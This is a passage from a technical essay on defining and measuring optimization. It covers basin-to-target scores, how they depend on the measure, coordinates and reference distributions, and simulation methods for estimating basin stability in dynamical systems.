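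Using a code that treats all targets of the same size equally doesn't help. Suppose we divide the state space into pieces the size of the target and number them. Naming one piece takes log₂(space/target) bits, and subtracting this from log₂(basin/target) leaves log₂(basin/space), the logarithm of basin stability, which is never above zero. The two-well system scores 6.64 − 7.64 = −1 at a tolerance of 0.01, and 13.29 − 14.29 = −1 at 0.0001. This usefully removes the dependence on tolerance, but the score can now be positive only if the code has a shorter description for the target than for most sets of its size.

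The standard general-purpose choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. That amount will usually be negligible for a house described atom by atom, but it can easily exceed the whole score for twenty coins.

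The correction also seems to penalize the second machine too heavily, since that machine brings every arrangement to the same end. A single run would give an observer no reason to be impressed, but they could write down the result, scramble the coins and run the machine again. It would then hit a target fixed in advance, which chance would do about one time in a million. The 21 bits of description need subtracting only once, while every run from a random start adds 20, so two runs leave 19 bits and five leave 79. The correction therefore makes sense when someone is guessing the target from a single outcome, but much less sense when they already know where all the starts lead.

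Yudkowsky's more recent account, in a May 2026 edit to the wiki page *Optimization*, fits this. He describes optimization as a viewpoint on a process from which you can easily predict features of the outcome by supposing that something forced them towards a target. For example, you can predict that a strong chess program will win, but if somebody writes down the target after the only run, there is no outcome left to predict.

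Altair thinks probability theory has already solved the problem. A fair coin is as likely to produce twenty heads in a row as any other sequence of twenty flips, but twenty heads make people suspect a coin that always lands heads. Even if only one coin in 10,000 always landed heads, such a coin would be about 100 times as likely an explanation as a fair one. A coin fixed to produce one particular jumbled sequence would explain that sequence equally well, but such a coin is far too improbable beforehand. Altair proposes using program length to set these prior probabilities, so that a final state with a short description counts as evidence of optimization. He adds that an optimizer's target should have a short description anyway, because the optimizer has to store it in a part of the system smaller than the whole. This argument about storage is plausible for a robot with a goal in its memory,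 but less plausible for a ball in a valley.

*Defining optimization* also says that tailored targets are not a serious challenge, though it expects a good definition to resolve them. This is not an independent opinion, because Altair says in *About this wiki* that he was writing the whole wiki himself when it began.

Altair expects humans and aliens to agree, in most cases, that a process needs explaining. One reader of Flint's essay took nearly the opposite view, arguing that in practice the choice of target set depends mostly on which states feel like a natural class to the observer, and that this feeling depends on what the observer has seen before. The feeling also reinforces itself, because people build systems around the classes they find natural, and later observers grow up surrounded by those systems. Altair is probably right about something as elaborate as a house, since no reasonable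 choice of language would make it look like a random heap of atoms. The reader is more convincing about small systems and borderline targets, where the choice of language can matter more than everything else.

### Reading the target off behaviour

AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar suggest inferring a system's target from its behavior. They use Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by a fixed rule. They place a pattern of cells in each of a chosen set of surroundings, which they call contexts, and let the rule run. A property is a set of possible states of the grid. The pattern reliably achieves a property if the grid enters that set at some step in every context. The smallest property it reliably achieves is its minimal property.

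For example, an eater is a pattern that destroys gliders, small groups of cells that travel across the grid, if they arrive along the right path. If every context contains one such glider, the grid always ends with the eater alone, so the minimal property has one state. (If the gliders all come along the same path, the state just before the collision would also qualify. Krakovna and Kumar mention a stricter version that excludes this state by requiring the grid to stay in the set.) If nothing on the grid ever changes, each context is its own final state, and the minimal property is as large as the set of contexts.

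In the two-well system, every trajectory from the basin (0, 2] eventually enters any interval around 1, however narrow. There is no smallest interval, so someone still has to choose a tolerance. Someone also has to choose the contexts. If they cover the whole space from −2 to 2, the minimal property has to include states near −1 and the point 0 as well as states near 1. With a single context, any one state on the trajectory is enough, so the target can again be tailored to that trajectory.

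Even with a good range of contexts, the smallest target set is defined by everything that always turns out the same, whether or not anybody wanted it. If Flint's building crew always finishes with the house built, the food eaten and the scrap wood in one corner, the smallest set requires all three. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure size. Counting states favours the full list, because each extra condition makes the set smaller, but measuring by description length would favour "the house is built".

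## How the score depends on the state space and the measure

Every score for the two-well system so far uses length in x, but the equation x' = x − x³ doesn't require that. Suppose x is the logarithm of a population, which biologists often use because populations grow by multiplying. Someone else might record the population itself, u = e^x. The system would be the same, since every trajectory would still go to the same place in the same time and the target set would still contain the same states.

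### One system in two coordinates

In terms of u, the state space runs from e^−2 ≈ 0.14 to e² ≈ 7.39, and the ridge is at u = 1, so the basin has length 6.39. The target runs from e^0.99 to e^1.01, a length of 0.0544. The ratio is therefore 117.5, and the score is 6.88 bits rather than 6.64. The basin's share of the whole space changes much more, from 50% to 88%, because e^x stretches the right-hand half of the interval and squeezes the left. Using e^−x instead stretches the left half and squeezes the right, so the basin fills only 12% of the space. The score is still 6.88 bits because the basin happens to be symmetric around x = 1.

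Someone working in u might also restate the tolerance as "within 0.01 of e", which would give 8.32 bits. That changes the target set as well as the measure, an easy mistake when two people both say they used a tolerance of 0.01.

A change of coordinates leaves a score unchanged only if the measure is transformed too, so that every set keeps its size. Under length in x, a short step has size dx. Since du = u dx, that size is du/u in the new coordinate. The size of the basin is then the integral of 1/u from 1 to e², which is 2, the size of the target is 0.02, and the ratio is 100 again. The disagreement arises because a measure that is uniform in x is not uniform in e^x.

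Changing units doesn't affect the score, since it multiplies the basin and the target by the same factor. But coordinates that stretch some regions more than others can produce any positive score. For example, a coordinate that stretches [0.99, 1.01] to half the length of the basin gives a score of one bit. Using entropies instead of sizes doesn't remove this dependence, because the entropy of a continuous quantity also changes with the coordinate. Relative entropy doesn't change with the coordinate, but it requires choosing a reference measure.

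### Variables that exist only to be reset

The choice of state space can matter even more. A reader of Flint's essay, *The ground of optimization* (2020), imagined adding dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. With k binary dummies, each state in the old basin becomes 2^k states, but the target includes only the states in which every dummy is zero. The ratio for the two-well system rises to 100 × 2^k and the score to 6.64 + k bits. Adding a thousand dummies raises the score to 1,006.64 bits without changing how x behaves.

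The same reader offered a less artificial case, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. It scores 32 bits if the variable has 32 bits, and more than eight million bits if the variable fills a megabyte. These scores correctly measure how much uncertainty the program removes. But clearing a megabyte is hardly harder than clearing 32 bits, and the reader complained that the score doesn't match the intuitive difficulty of an optimization problem.

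The extra k bits appear only if the target requires the dummies to be zero. If the target is "x within 0.01 of 1, whatever the dummies are", both the basin and the target grow by a factor of 2^k and the score stays at 6.64. The objection is therefore most serious if we define the target as the smallest set that the system always reaches, and much weaker if we name the target first. Naming the target first doesn't help with the zeroing program, however, because zero is the named target.

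The reader suggested using Occam's razor to choose the simplest state space. This removes made-up dummies, as does Flint's rule that states must be physical, but it helps less with real ones. If a thousand pendulums are hung from the ceiling of the building crew's chamber, they will all come to rest while the crew works. A target of "house built, pendulums still" then scores far more than "house built". The simplest description of the chamber omits the pendulums only if someone has already decided that they don't matter. The reader conceded that the result would still depend on the observer's prior beliefs, but hoped that different observers might at least agree to within a constant, as they do with Kolmogorov complexity.

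The reader also suggested accounting for how many other optimizing systems share the target. In the zeroing program, a two-bit variable has four states, and a rule assigns a next state to each, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible rules. Sixteen of these eventually bring every state to 00 and keep it there, which is one rule in 16, or 4 bits. For an n-bit variable, the fraction is one in 2^(2n), so this count doubles the original score instead of stopping its growth. It also gives the same score for every other single-state target. Counting short programs instead of rules works better, because "set everything to zero" is a short instruction however large the variable is, but the score then depends on the programming language.

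### Counting states and expected disturbances

Even counting states involves a choice of measure, because it depends on which states are treated as distinct. A computer that simulates the two-well system stores x as a floating-point number, and these numbers lie much closer together near zero. In the 32-bit format, the basin contains about 1.07 billion of them and the target about 252,000, which gives a score of 12.06 bits. In the 64-bit format, the score is 15.06 bits. The score rises mostly because of states right beside the ridge, since 91% of the 32-bit numbers in the basin are smaller than 0.001.

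Another option is to base the measure on the disturbances that someone expects. Suppose they displace x from 1 by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, and we ignore any that would take x outside the interval. The basin then has 98% of the probability, which is its basin stability, and the score is 5.90 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises basin stability to almost 100% but lowers the score to 3.65 bits, because more of the displaced states are still inside the target.

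| Measure | Score (bits) | Basin's share of the space |
|---|---|---|
| Length in x | 6.64 | 50% |
| Length in e^x | 6.88 | 88% |
| Length in e^−x | 6.88 | 12% |
| Count of 32-bit numbers | 12.06 | 50% |
| Count of 64-bit numbers | 15.06 | 50% |
| Expected disturbances, standard deviation 0.5 | 5.90 | 98% |
| Expected disturbances, standard deviation 0.1 | 3.65 | almost 100% |

Altair's *Draft* argues for a distribution of this kind. People ask about robustness because they are uncertain what will happen, he says, so they should look at the results over a distribution of states, which may be narrow in the few dimensions they know and wide in the rest. This seems the best choice on the list for an engineer with records of past disturbances. But the score then depends on where the system is, so it changes if someone moves the system somewhere calmer.

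### Phase-space volume and Liouville's theorem

For mechanical systems, physicists have a standard measure, which is volume in phase space, the space of all positions and momenta. In a Hamiltonian system, a single energy function H(q, p) determines how the position q and the momentum p change:

q' = ∂H/∂p and p' = −∂H/∂q

To find how fast a small region of phase space grows, add up how fast the motion spreads it out in each direction:

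∂q'/∂q + ∂p'/∂p = ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0

The region can stretch and bend, but its volume never changes. This is Liouville's theorem, and it holds for any number of positions and momenta.

The Duffing oscillator without friction is a Hamiltonian system. If the mass is 1, its momentum equals its velocity v, and the equations are x' = v and v' = x − x³. The mass swings forever, and every region of starting states keeps its area. Friction changes the second equation to, for example, v' = x − x³ − 0.2v. Areas then shrink in proportion to e^(−0.2t), which is about 0.29 bits per unit of time, and the mass settles. The friction term represents the effect of a huge number of atoms that absorb the energy. If the state includes those atoms, volumes in the full state space stay constant, so a positive score requires either leaving the atoms out or describing the whole system coarsely.

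Daniel C builds a coarse description by dividing phase space into cells and setting the probability of moving from one cell to another to the share of the first cell's volume that flows into the second. By Liouville's theorem, a distribution spread over the cells in proportion to their volumes stays that way, so volume is a natural measure of a cell's size. Counting cells instead can give a very different score. Suppose a description of the universe has 1,000 cells, and one of them, equilibrium, contains all but a millionth of the volume. The drift towards equilibrium scores 9.97 bits if every cell counts equally and 0.0000014 bits by volume. Flint needs a measure like volume to conclude that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

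Cosmologists have faced a similar problem. In some models of the early universe, a field with the same value everywhere drives the expansion, and very different starting conditions seem to lead to the same behaviour. This looks like an attractor, which Liouville's theorem forbids. Remmen and Carroll (2013) explain in *Attractor solutions in scalar-field cosmology* that the apparent attractors are places where the conserved measure becomes infinitely dense when one plots the field against its rate of change.

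The two-well system also has a conserved measure, in which the size of a short step dx is the time the system takes to cross it, dx/|x − x³|. The states between 0.5 and 0.6 then have size 0.26. The state that starts at 0.5 always trails the state that starts at 0.6 by 0.26 time units, so the set keeps that size forever. After ten units of time its width in x is about a billionth, but its size is still 0.26, so this measure does not show the convergence. Every interval around 1 has infinite size, as does the basin, so the score is undefined.

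Even with a conserved measure, researchers still have to choose where to make the distribution uniform. *Inflationary Attractors and their Measures* (2013) treats all universes with a given expansion rate as equally likely and finds that they are no longer equally likely at other expansion rates. According to *w = -1 as an Attractor* (Sloan, 2016), some calculations give a tiny probability of inflation, a burst of very rapid early expansion, and others give a probability near one, because they set up the measure at different energy densities. These results are consistent with Liouville's theorem because a narrowing in one variable comes with a spread in another.

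### What would have happened without the optimizer

Using a reference distribution that describes what happens without optimization seems to avoid several of these difficulties. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes one throughout and suggests reading it as one's beliefs about the outcome if nobody acts. A reader of the article showed why some such distribution is necessary. If the list of outcomes includes vastly many ways to break the laws of physics, and all outcomes count equally, then anything that leaves those laws intact scores as an extremely strong optimizer. A sensible reference distribution gives the impossible outcomes zero probability, so they don't affect the score. Dummy variables that would be zero anyway don't affect it either, because requiring them to be zero makes a target no less probable and so adds no bits.

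For a simple attractor, though, it is hard to say what "without the optimizer" means. The only thing to remove from the two-well system is its rule. If we replace the rule with x' = 0, the state stays where it started, and the reference distribution is the distribution of starting states. We still have to choose whether that distribution is uniform in x, uniform in e^x or something else. The reference distribution is just as unclear in Altair's example of a rocket that brings samples back from another planet. One could compare the rocket with one that might be anywhere between the planets, with every outcome that releases the same energy, or with every path from the launch site that has that energy. The rocket's arrival becomes less surprising as one assumes more about the rocket.

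Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, raises a deeper objection in *Meaning and agency* (2023), using an example from Yudkowsky. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. Suppose the route has ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one sequence of turns works. A driver who turned at random would arrive once in 59,049 tries, so the friend scores 15.8 bits. But Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend turns at random. If he gives them a 95% chance of arriving, the arrival scores only 0.07 bits. To get 15.8 bits, he has to forget that his friend is competent while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspects that a general method for doing this would need an "agency detector", because one must locate the agent in order to forget it.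 If so, we could use the measure to check a suspected agent, but not to find one.

Altair replied that people do this easily. To judge a friend's competence, they imagine what a typical person would do in the friend's place. Sometimes they have nothing to forget, because they already had an expectation, as when someone climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of houses. He also proposed using the baseline from his counterfactual optimization, which is an average over the system's trajectories. The average includes the optimizer's own trajectory but dilutes it. Demski agreed that people can imagine such baselines, but doubted that anyone could define the operation mathematically without an agent detector. Averaging avoids the detector but requires a measure over trajectories. Altair accepted this because he thinks optimization is "only meaningful relative to some other expectation".

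Demski's objection seems to rule out using the score to discover unknown agents. It matters less to someone comparing two robots in the same room, because they can remove the robots from the room.

His own proposal uses an observer's honest beliefs and doesn't need a reference distribution for what would happen without the agent. Alice regards Bob as an agent with a certain goal if, after learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice to achieve that goal. This test gives a yes or no rather than a number, but it can also rank agents. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but would not still follow Bob after hearing Carol's.

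A reader found that the ranking is not always transitive. Suppose Y and Z each try to match a hidden coin, and Y fails 25% of the time but Z only 1%. X knows nothing about the coin and signals only whether Z has failed. One should follow Y after hearing X, and Z after hearing Y, but not always Z after hearing X. It is also unclear how to apply Demski's test to a ball in a valley, which makes no choices.

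### Knowledge and difficulty

Another reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker, objected that a score based on probabilities describes the observer's knowledge. Somebody who wrote an optimization program and knows where it will end up won't be surprised by the result. It would be strange if the program therefore stopped being an optimizer to that person, and stranger still if nothing were an optimizer to somebody who knew everything. Altair answered that the relevant surprise is what one would feel if there were no optimizer, which one can imagine without believing it.

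A further reply used the example of a robot that tidies rooms. If the room would have a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. Those bits don't come from uncertainty about the robot. Someone who became more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy would give the robot a higher score.

This answers Baker's worry that the score must shrink as knowledge grows, but it doesn't make the score independent of knowledge. An observer who was certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy would have to give the robot infinitely many bits. The figure of 11 bits depends on a small doubt about what would happen in an empty room. The same reply suggested replacing imagination with a controlled experiment, setting up the messy room twice and putting the robot in it only once. A single pair of trials shows whether the robot made a difference, but not how many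 bits it should score. To be 95% confident that the chance of a tidy room is below 1/2,048, one would need about 6,000 trials without the robot, none ending in a tidy room. One would also have to decide how the mess should vary between trials.

The reader with the two buttons, one for the best possible world and one for a taco, wanted the score to reflect how hard a goal is to reach. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Picking up a water bottle is trivial if it is within reach, but extremely difficult if it must first be built from matter in thermodynamic equilibrium. A suitable reference distribution can reflect these differences. If the default chance of having a taco within the hour is 1/4 in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, the scores are 2 bits and about 20 bits. But the reader thought that finding the right default distribution was the entire problem,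 because it requires knowing why tacos are rarer in deserts, which is close to what the measure was supposed to capture.

Even with a correct default distribution, the score can misrepresent difficulty. If somebody in a taco shop with money in hand would normally order a taco only once in a million visits, ordering one scores about 20 bits even though it takes no effort. Difficulty is easier to capture by asking how often a random choice among the available actions would succeed. Each of the two buttons then scores one bit, and crossing the desert to find a taco scores many. But this brings back the problem of coordinates, because someone has to decide what counts as an action. A reader of *Meaning and agency* gave the example of a child struggling to pick up an object. An adult would probably do even worse if they had to choose the angle of every joint or the timing of every nerve signal.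 Someone choosing nerve signals at random would almost never pick up the object, but someone choosing at random between "pick it up" and "leave it" would succeed half the time.

### Sizes based on complexity

Altair answers the complaint about observers mainly with Kolmogorov complexity. He argues that an ice cube has a shorter complete description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it. He therefore suspects that a system is objectively undergoing optimization if the complexity of its state is falling, though he was still working on the mathematics. Daniel C makes a related case using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules and has to store what it learns. The free space in the demon's memory limits how much more it can sort, and that limit shouldn't depend on what an outsider believes about the memory.

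Altair's suggestion faces an obstacle similar to Liouville's theorem. If a simple, reversible rule governs a complete system, the initial state, the rule and t are enough to specify the system's state at time t. The shortest description of the state can therefore grow by little more than the length of a description of t. Because the rule can also be run backwards, the shortest description can't shrink by much more than that either. Complexity can fall by a large amount only in part of a system or in a coarse description of it.

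The score also depends on how complexity is used. Consider the machines that turn twenty coins to all heads or to a jumbled arrangement, and the code that describes all heads in 2 bits and nearly every other arrangement in 21. If the score is the fall in complexity from a typical start, the all-heads machine gets 19 bits and the other gets 0. Complexity can instead determine the size of a set, if each n-bit description has a weight of 2^−n and the set's size is the sum of its descriptions' weights. All heads then has a weight of about 1/4, the jumbled arrangement has 1/2,097,152, and all the arrangements together have 1. The basin-to-target scores are 2 bits for the all-heads machine and 21 bits for the other, which reverses the ranking. This measure makes simple targets large, on the assumption that simple states are likely to come about anyway.

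Baez and Stay show in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2012) that the entropy based on program length is a special case of the entropy in statistical mechanics, given a fixed universal machine to run the programs. Choosing that machine is like choosing a measure, but it matters less than the choice of measure usually does. If switching machines changes description lengths by at most c bits, it changes the basin-to-target score by at most about 2c.

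This measure also limits the effect of the dummies. A long row of zeros has a very short description, so adding a million dummies that the system resets to zero raises the score by at most a few dozen bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine, instead of by a million. The measure is impractical because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

### Comparisons that survive a change of measure

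The choice of measure affects the score much more than it affects whether a system converges. Every state in (0, 2] reaches the target, so any probability distribution over the basin eventually has nearly all its weight on the target. Sloan reaches a similar conclusion in cosmology, where any measure based on observable quantities becomes sharply peaked around the solutions with maximal expansion, even though the probability of inflation can be high or low depending on the measure.

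Some rankings hold under every measure. If two systems share a state space, and one has a basin that contains the other's and a target that lies inside the other's, its score can't be lower. Without this nesting, the ranking can change. Section 2's variant of the two-well system has the same basin, but its attractor is at 0.1. Neither target lies inside the other, and the result depends on the coordinate:

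| Attractor | Uniform in x | Uniform in e^x | Uniform in e^−x |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 | 6.64 bits | 6.88 bits | 6.88 bits |
| At 0.1 | 6.64 bits | 8.18 bits | 5.58 bits |

A change of measure is less likely to reverse a large difference in score than a small one. If switching measures enlarges some parts of the basin up to r times as much as others, the score changes by at most log₂ r bits. Switching from x to e^x on the interval (0, 2] gives r = 7.39, so no score can change by more than 2.9 bits, and a lead of more than 5.8 bits between two systems with that basin cannot be reversed. Switching to a count of 32-bit numbers gives an r of about 2¹²⁶, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. In Flint's sealed chamber with a tree in it, most arrangements of the atoms are a uniform haze, a tiny fraction include soil, and a far tinier fraction include a living tree. These differences are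 so large that no moderate change of measure would change the order.

The effect of the tolerance also stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates. With a point attractor in one dimension, halving a small tolerance adds one bit whether the measure is uniform in x or in e^x, so the scores under the two measures stay about 0.23 bits apart.

Comparisons between systems with different state spaces are the least reliable, because no single measure covers both spaces. A thermostat's score and a chess program's score are both in bits, but adding variables to either system's state space can raise its score. Reference distributions help only if the same rule determines both, such as using the distribution of outcomes with the device switched off. Even then, the comparison shows which result would have been less likely without the device, which may not be the harder one to achieve. Distance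 measures also require a choice of units for each variable, and this choice affects any measure of worst-case perturbations.

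## Estimating basin volume by simulation

After choosing a measure, we still have to determine which states are in the basin. This is easy for the two-well system, because the ridge at 0 is the only boundary. Many systems have hundreds of variables and no formula for the boundary. For these, the usual approach is to simulate the system from many random starting states and count how many reach the attractor.

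### Drawing starts and counting returns

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed basin stability as a measure and gave a simple procedure for estimating it:

1. Choose a region of the state space that covers the disturbances of interest. (A probability distribution over states also works.)
2. Draw N starting states from it at random.
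3. Simulate the system from each one until it is clear where it ends up.
4. Count the starts that reach the attractor and divide by N.

Each start is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p, the true basin stability. With N starts, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and p, is √(p(1−p)/N), so halving it takes four times as many starts. The error is largest when p is one half, as in the two-well system, where it is 0.022 with 500 starts and 0.0016 with 100,000.

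The number of variables does not appear in the formula, so a system with 300 variables needs no more starts than a system with one, although each simulation takes longer.

Multiplying the estimated share by the volume of the region gives the volume of the basin, which is used to compute the basin-to-target score. Because the score is a logarithm, its error depends on the relative error in the share. Overestimating the share by 10% adds 0.14 bits, whether the true share is one half or one in a million.

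### What linear stability missed

Menck and colleagues wanted an alternative to linear stability analysis, which measures only how quickly very small disturbances die out. They use a simple model of a rainforest to show what that analysis can miss. In the model, trees cover a fraction C of an area. When C is above a critical threshold, it changes at the rate r(1−C)C − xC, where r is a growth rate and x a death rate. Below the threshold there is too little rain for new growth, and the rate is −xC.

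With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at C = 0.8, and small disturbances die out at the rate r − x = 0.8. A drier climate raises the threshold. If the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the forest's basin shrinks from 80% of the range between 0 and 1 to 40%. Losing a little over a quarter of the trees is then enough to lose the rest, whereas before it took three quarters. Small disturbances still die out at the rate 0.8, so someone who measured only that rate would see no warning.

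Menck and colleagues mainly applied basin stability to networks whose parts must stay in step, such as the generators in a power grid. Linear theory predicts that randomly wired networks do this best, yet real power grids and neural networks are much more regular. They simulated networks of 100 Rössler oscillators, which are chaotic systems with three variables each. They arranged the oscillators in a ring, linked each to its eight nearest neighbours, then rewired some links at random. As they rewired more links, the linear measure steadily improved, but the basin stability of the synchronized state fell roughly exponentially.

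They conjecture that real networks are a compromise between the two. The evidence for this is weaker, because they compared four power grids and four neural networks with their simulated networks only by the pattern of links, and did not estimate the basin stability of any real grid or brain.

*Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026) repeats the oscillator experiment and finds the same overall trend as Menck and colleagues, but a more stable synchronized state than they reported. It also presents an estimator that matches the accuracy of dense sampling with a little over a sixth of the computation.

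### Basins too small to hit

Sampling works badly when the basin is a tiny part of the region. The 20 two-well copies that must all reach 1 have a basin stability of about one in a million. A sample of 100,000 starts will contain about 0.1 successes on average, and has about a 90% chance of containing none. With no successes, one can be 95% confident that the basin's share of the region is below about 3 in 100,000, but it could be far smaller, so the sample gives no lower limit on the score. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 105 million starts.

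Because the copies are independent, one can estimate the share for a single copy from 100,000 starts and raise it to the twentieth power, with a relative error of about 6%. Few systems can be split into independent parts in this way, so the method is rarely available.

Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, developed a more general method. The idea is that a ratio of one in a million is hard to measure directly, but it is also the product of twenty ratios of about one half, and each of those is easy to measure. The method works as follows:

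1. Find the largest ball around the attractor that fits inside the basin. A formula gives its volume.
2. Run many random walks inside the basin, rejecting any step that would leave it.
3. Tie each walk to the attractor with an imaginary spring. Walks with stiff springs stay near the ball, and a walk with no spring can wander through the whole basin.
4. Now and then, swap the positions of two walks with similar springs, so that the loose ones don't get stuck in a remote corner.
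5. Compare how often walks with similar springs visit the places they share. This gives the ratio of the volumes they effectively cover. Chaining these ratios together, from the ball out to the walk with no spring, gives the volume of the basin.

In *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, Casiulis and Martiniani (2022) tested the method on cubes in many dimensions, whose volumes are easy to calculate. The basin of the twenty copies is such a cube, in 20 dimensions, with the attractor at its centre. For comparison, they drew 100 million random points from the smallest ball containing the cube. By 30 dimensions, this gave a volume of practically zero. The random walks still gave a volume within 10% of the right answer in 500 dimensions, where the cube fills only about 10⁻¹⁵⁶ of the ball.

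However, every step of every walk requires checking that the walk is still inside the basin. This check takes a few comparisons for a cube but a complete simulation for a real basin.

### Basins with tentacles

The cube also shows how misleading the region around an attractor can be. For the twenty copies, the largest ball that fits inside the basin has a radius of 1, because pushing a single copy from 1 to 0 takes the system out of the basin. That ball contains about one part in 40 million of the basin's volume. A typical state in the basin is about 2.6 away from the attractor, in one of the corners.

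Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, found a stranger shape in a ring of 83 identical oscillators. The state of each oscillator is an angle θ, which moves towards the angles of its two neighbours:

θᵢ' = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

The ring can settle with all the angles equal (q = 0) or with the angles making q complete turns around it. The states with q from −20 to 20 are stable, so there are 41 attractors.

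Two earlier teams disagreed about the basin sizes. One sampled random starts and found sizes proportional to e^(−kq²), for some constant k. The other calculated the distance from each attractor to the edge of its basin, treated the basin as a cube of matching size, and concluded that the sizes fell off as e^(−4|q|).

Zhang and Strogatz ran up to 10 million random starts. No start reached a state with more than eight turns in either direction, but the estimates for fewer than seven turns had settled after a million starts, and they clearly supported the first team's result. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so it didn't matter that the starts were far too sparse to cover an 83-dimensional space.

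To see what had gone wrong with the cubes, Zhang and Strogatz moved away from each attractor in 1,000 random directions and recorded where they first left the basin. Cubes of that size around all 41 attractors would together fill less than 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. Nearly all the random starting points that reached an attractor were farther from it than these first exits. Their typical distance from it, averaged over the oscillators, was about 1.8 radians, which is also the typical distance between two random states. Zhang and Strogatz often left a basin and later re-entered it while moving outwards along a straight line. They compare the basins to octopuses, with a compact head around the attractor and almost all the volume in long tentacles.

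Zhang and Strogatz also give a reason to expect tentacles in other systems. Suppose every basin fitted inside a cube 90% as wide as the state space. In 83 dimensions, filling the space would take more than 6,000 such cubes, but the ring has only 41 attractors, so some basins must stretch further. The argument doesn't apply to the twenty two-well copies, which have 2²⁰ attractors and cube-shaped basins. It also doesn't prove that the wide basins have tentacles, because a system with a single attractor can have a basin that fills the space. Zhang and Strogatz acknowledge this and predict tentacles for systems with many dimensions and a modest number of attractors.

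Groisman (2026), in *The Tentacles Landscape*, proved the picture for a slightly different ring. In his version, the pull between neighbours keeps growing until they are half a turn apart, whereas the sine weakens after a quarter turn. The number of turns then never changes, so one can read off the basin from the starting state by adding up the differences between neighbouring angles. In a random start, these differences are almost independent, so their sum follows a bell curve. For a large number n of oscillators, the basin with q turns has a share of about

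√(6/(πn)) × e^(−6q²/n)

With 83 oscillators, this is 15% for q = 0 and about 0.01% for q = 10.

Groisman's results also give the size of the octopus's head. For q = 0 and 83 oscillators, the nearest edge of the basin is 2.2 from the attractor (measuring distance over all the angles together). His formulas for large n suggest that a line in a random direction first leaves the basin at about 6.8, and that a typical state in the basin is about 16.5 from the attractor. He also proves that almost every straight line from an attractor enters every basin infinitely often. This is weaker evidence for tentacles than it sounds, because a line that keeps wrapping around a space of angles would also keep hitting a compact ball.

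Some small basins in high-dimensional spaces have no tentacles. In *Rare but stable*, Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026) studied swarmalators, which are oscillators that also move, in this case on a ring. Each one responds to all the others. The model has families of stable patterns that nobody had noticed, and none of the million random starts at each system size reached them.

The researchers then started from the patterns and added random kicks. A pattern with q twists survives kicks of up to about 0.46/q radians per coordinate, and one with m clusters survives up to about 0.34/m. With much larger kicks, the probability of returning to the pattern fell to zero, whereas the ring of oscillators with neighbour coupling still sometimes returned in the same test. They conclude that the swarmalator basins are compact cores.

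"Basin" has a looser meaning here, however. For most of these patterns, the system doesn't return exactly to the original pattern after a perturbation. It stays slightly altered, and the researchers counted it as the same pattern if a measure of order stayed above about 0.9. If a basin may contain only states that converge to the exact pattern, these basins have no volume. But the patterns do withstand small perturbations, which a sample of random starts could not have revealed.

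### Fractal and riddled boundaries

The procedure also assumes that each simulation identifies the correct basin for its starting state. This is hardest near a boundary, where a tiny numerical error can put the state on the wrong side. If starting states are accurate only to within ε, the outcome is uncertain for every start within ε of the boundary. In the two-well system with ε = 0.001, these starts make up 0.05% of the interval, and making ε ten times smaller makes that share ten times smaller.

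A fractal boundary has fine detail at every scale, so much more of the space is close to it. The uncertain share is then proportional to ε^α, where α is the dimension of the state space minus the dimension of the boundary. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of basins with code to reproduce them, includes a two-variable system whose boundary has dimension 1.8. Its α is 0.2, so halving the uncertain share requires knowing the starting state 32 times more accurately.

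Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, tested how much rounding errors affect the estimates. They simulated a pendulum with friction and a periodic push, which spins in two of its four main attractors and swings in the other two. Its basins are so entangled that every point on the boundary of one also borders others. They rounded every calculation to a chosen number of digits, up to 16. Some starts ended at different attractors depending on the number of digits, but the basin stabilities estimated from 1,000 starts mostly stayed within one standard error of the most precise values. Presumably the errors moved about as many starts into each basin as out of it.

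Riddled basins are worse because no disturbance is small enough to guarantee that the system returns, even if the basin has a large volume. A basin is riddled if every disc around any of its points, however small, includes a region of positive area that belongs to another basin. Experiments with laser-cooled ions have shown signs of this structure.

Schultz and colleagues tested a mathematical example with three basins, each riddled with the other two. The estimates of basin stability varied by up to 50% with the number of digits used and did not converge. They were reliable only for starting points close to an attractor, where that attractor's own basin fills nearly all the space. Schultz and colleagues suggest running the whole estimate in both single and double precision. If the two results differ by less than the standard error, rounding is probably not a serious problem.

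A picture of the basins is also useful but can be misleading. *Alternate states and intermingledness in complex high-dimensional systems* (2026) includes an example in which the basins interlace everywhere and look thoroughly mixed, although the boundaries between them are smooth.

### Errors from the solver

A careless simulation can put starts in the wrong basin even when the boundary is simple. The most basic way to simulate the two-well system is to move x in steps of length h:

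new x = x + h(x − x³)

With h = 0.5, a start at 2 lands on −1 in a single step and stays there. Every start above 1.73 also jumps over the ridge, so the simulation assigns 13% of the right-hand basin to the wrong attractor. The same error occurs on the left, so the estimated basin stability is still 50%, and checking that number alone would not reveal the problem.

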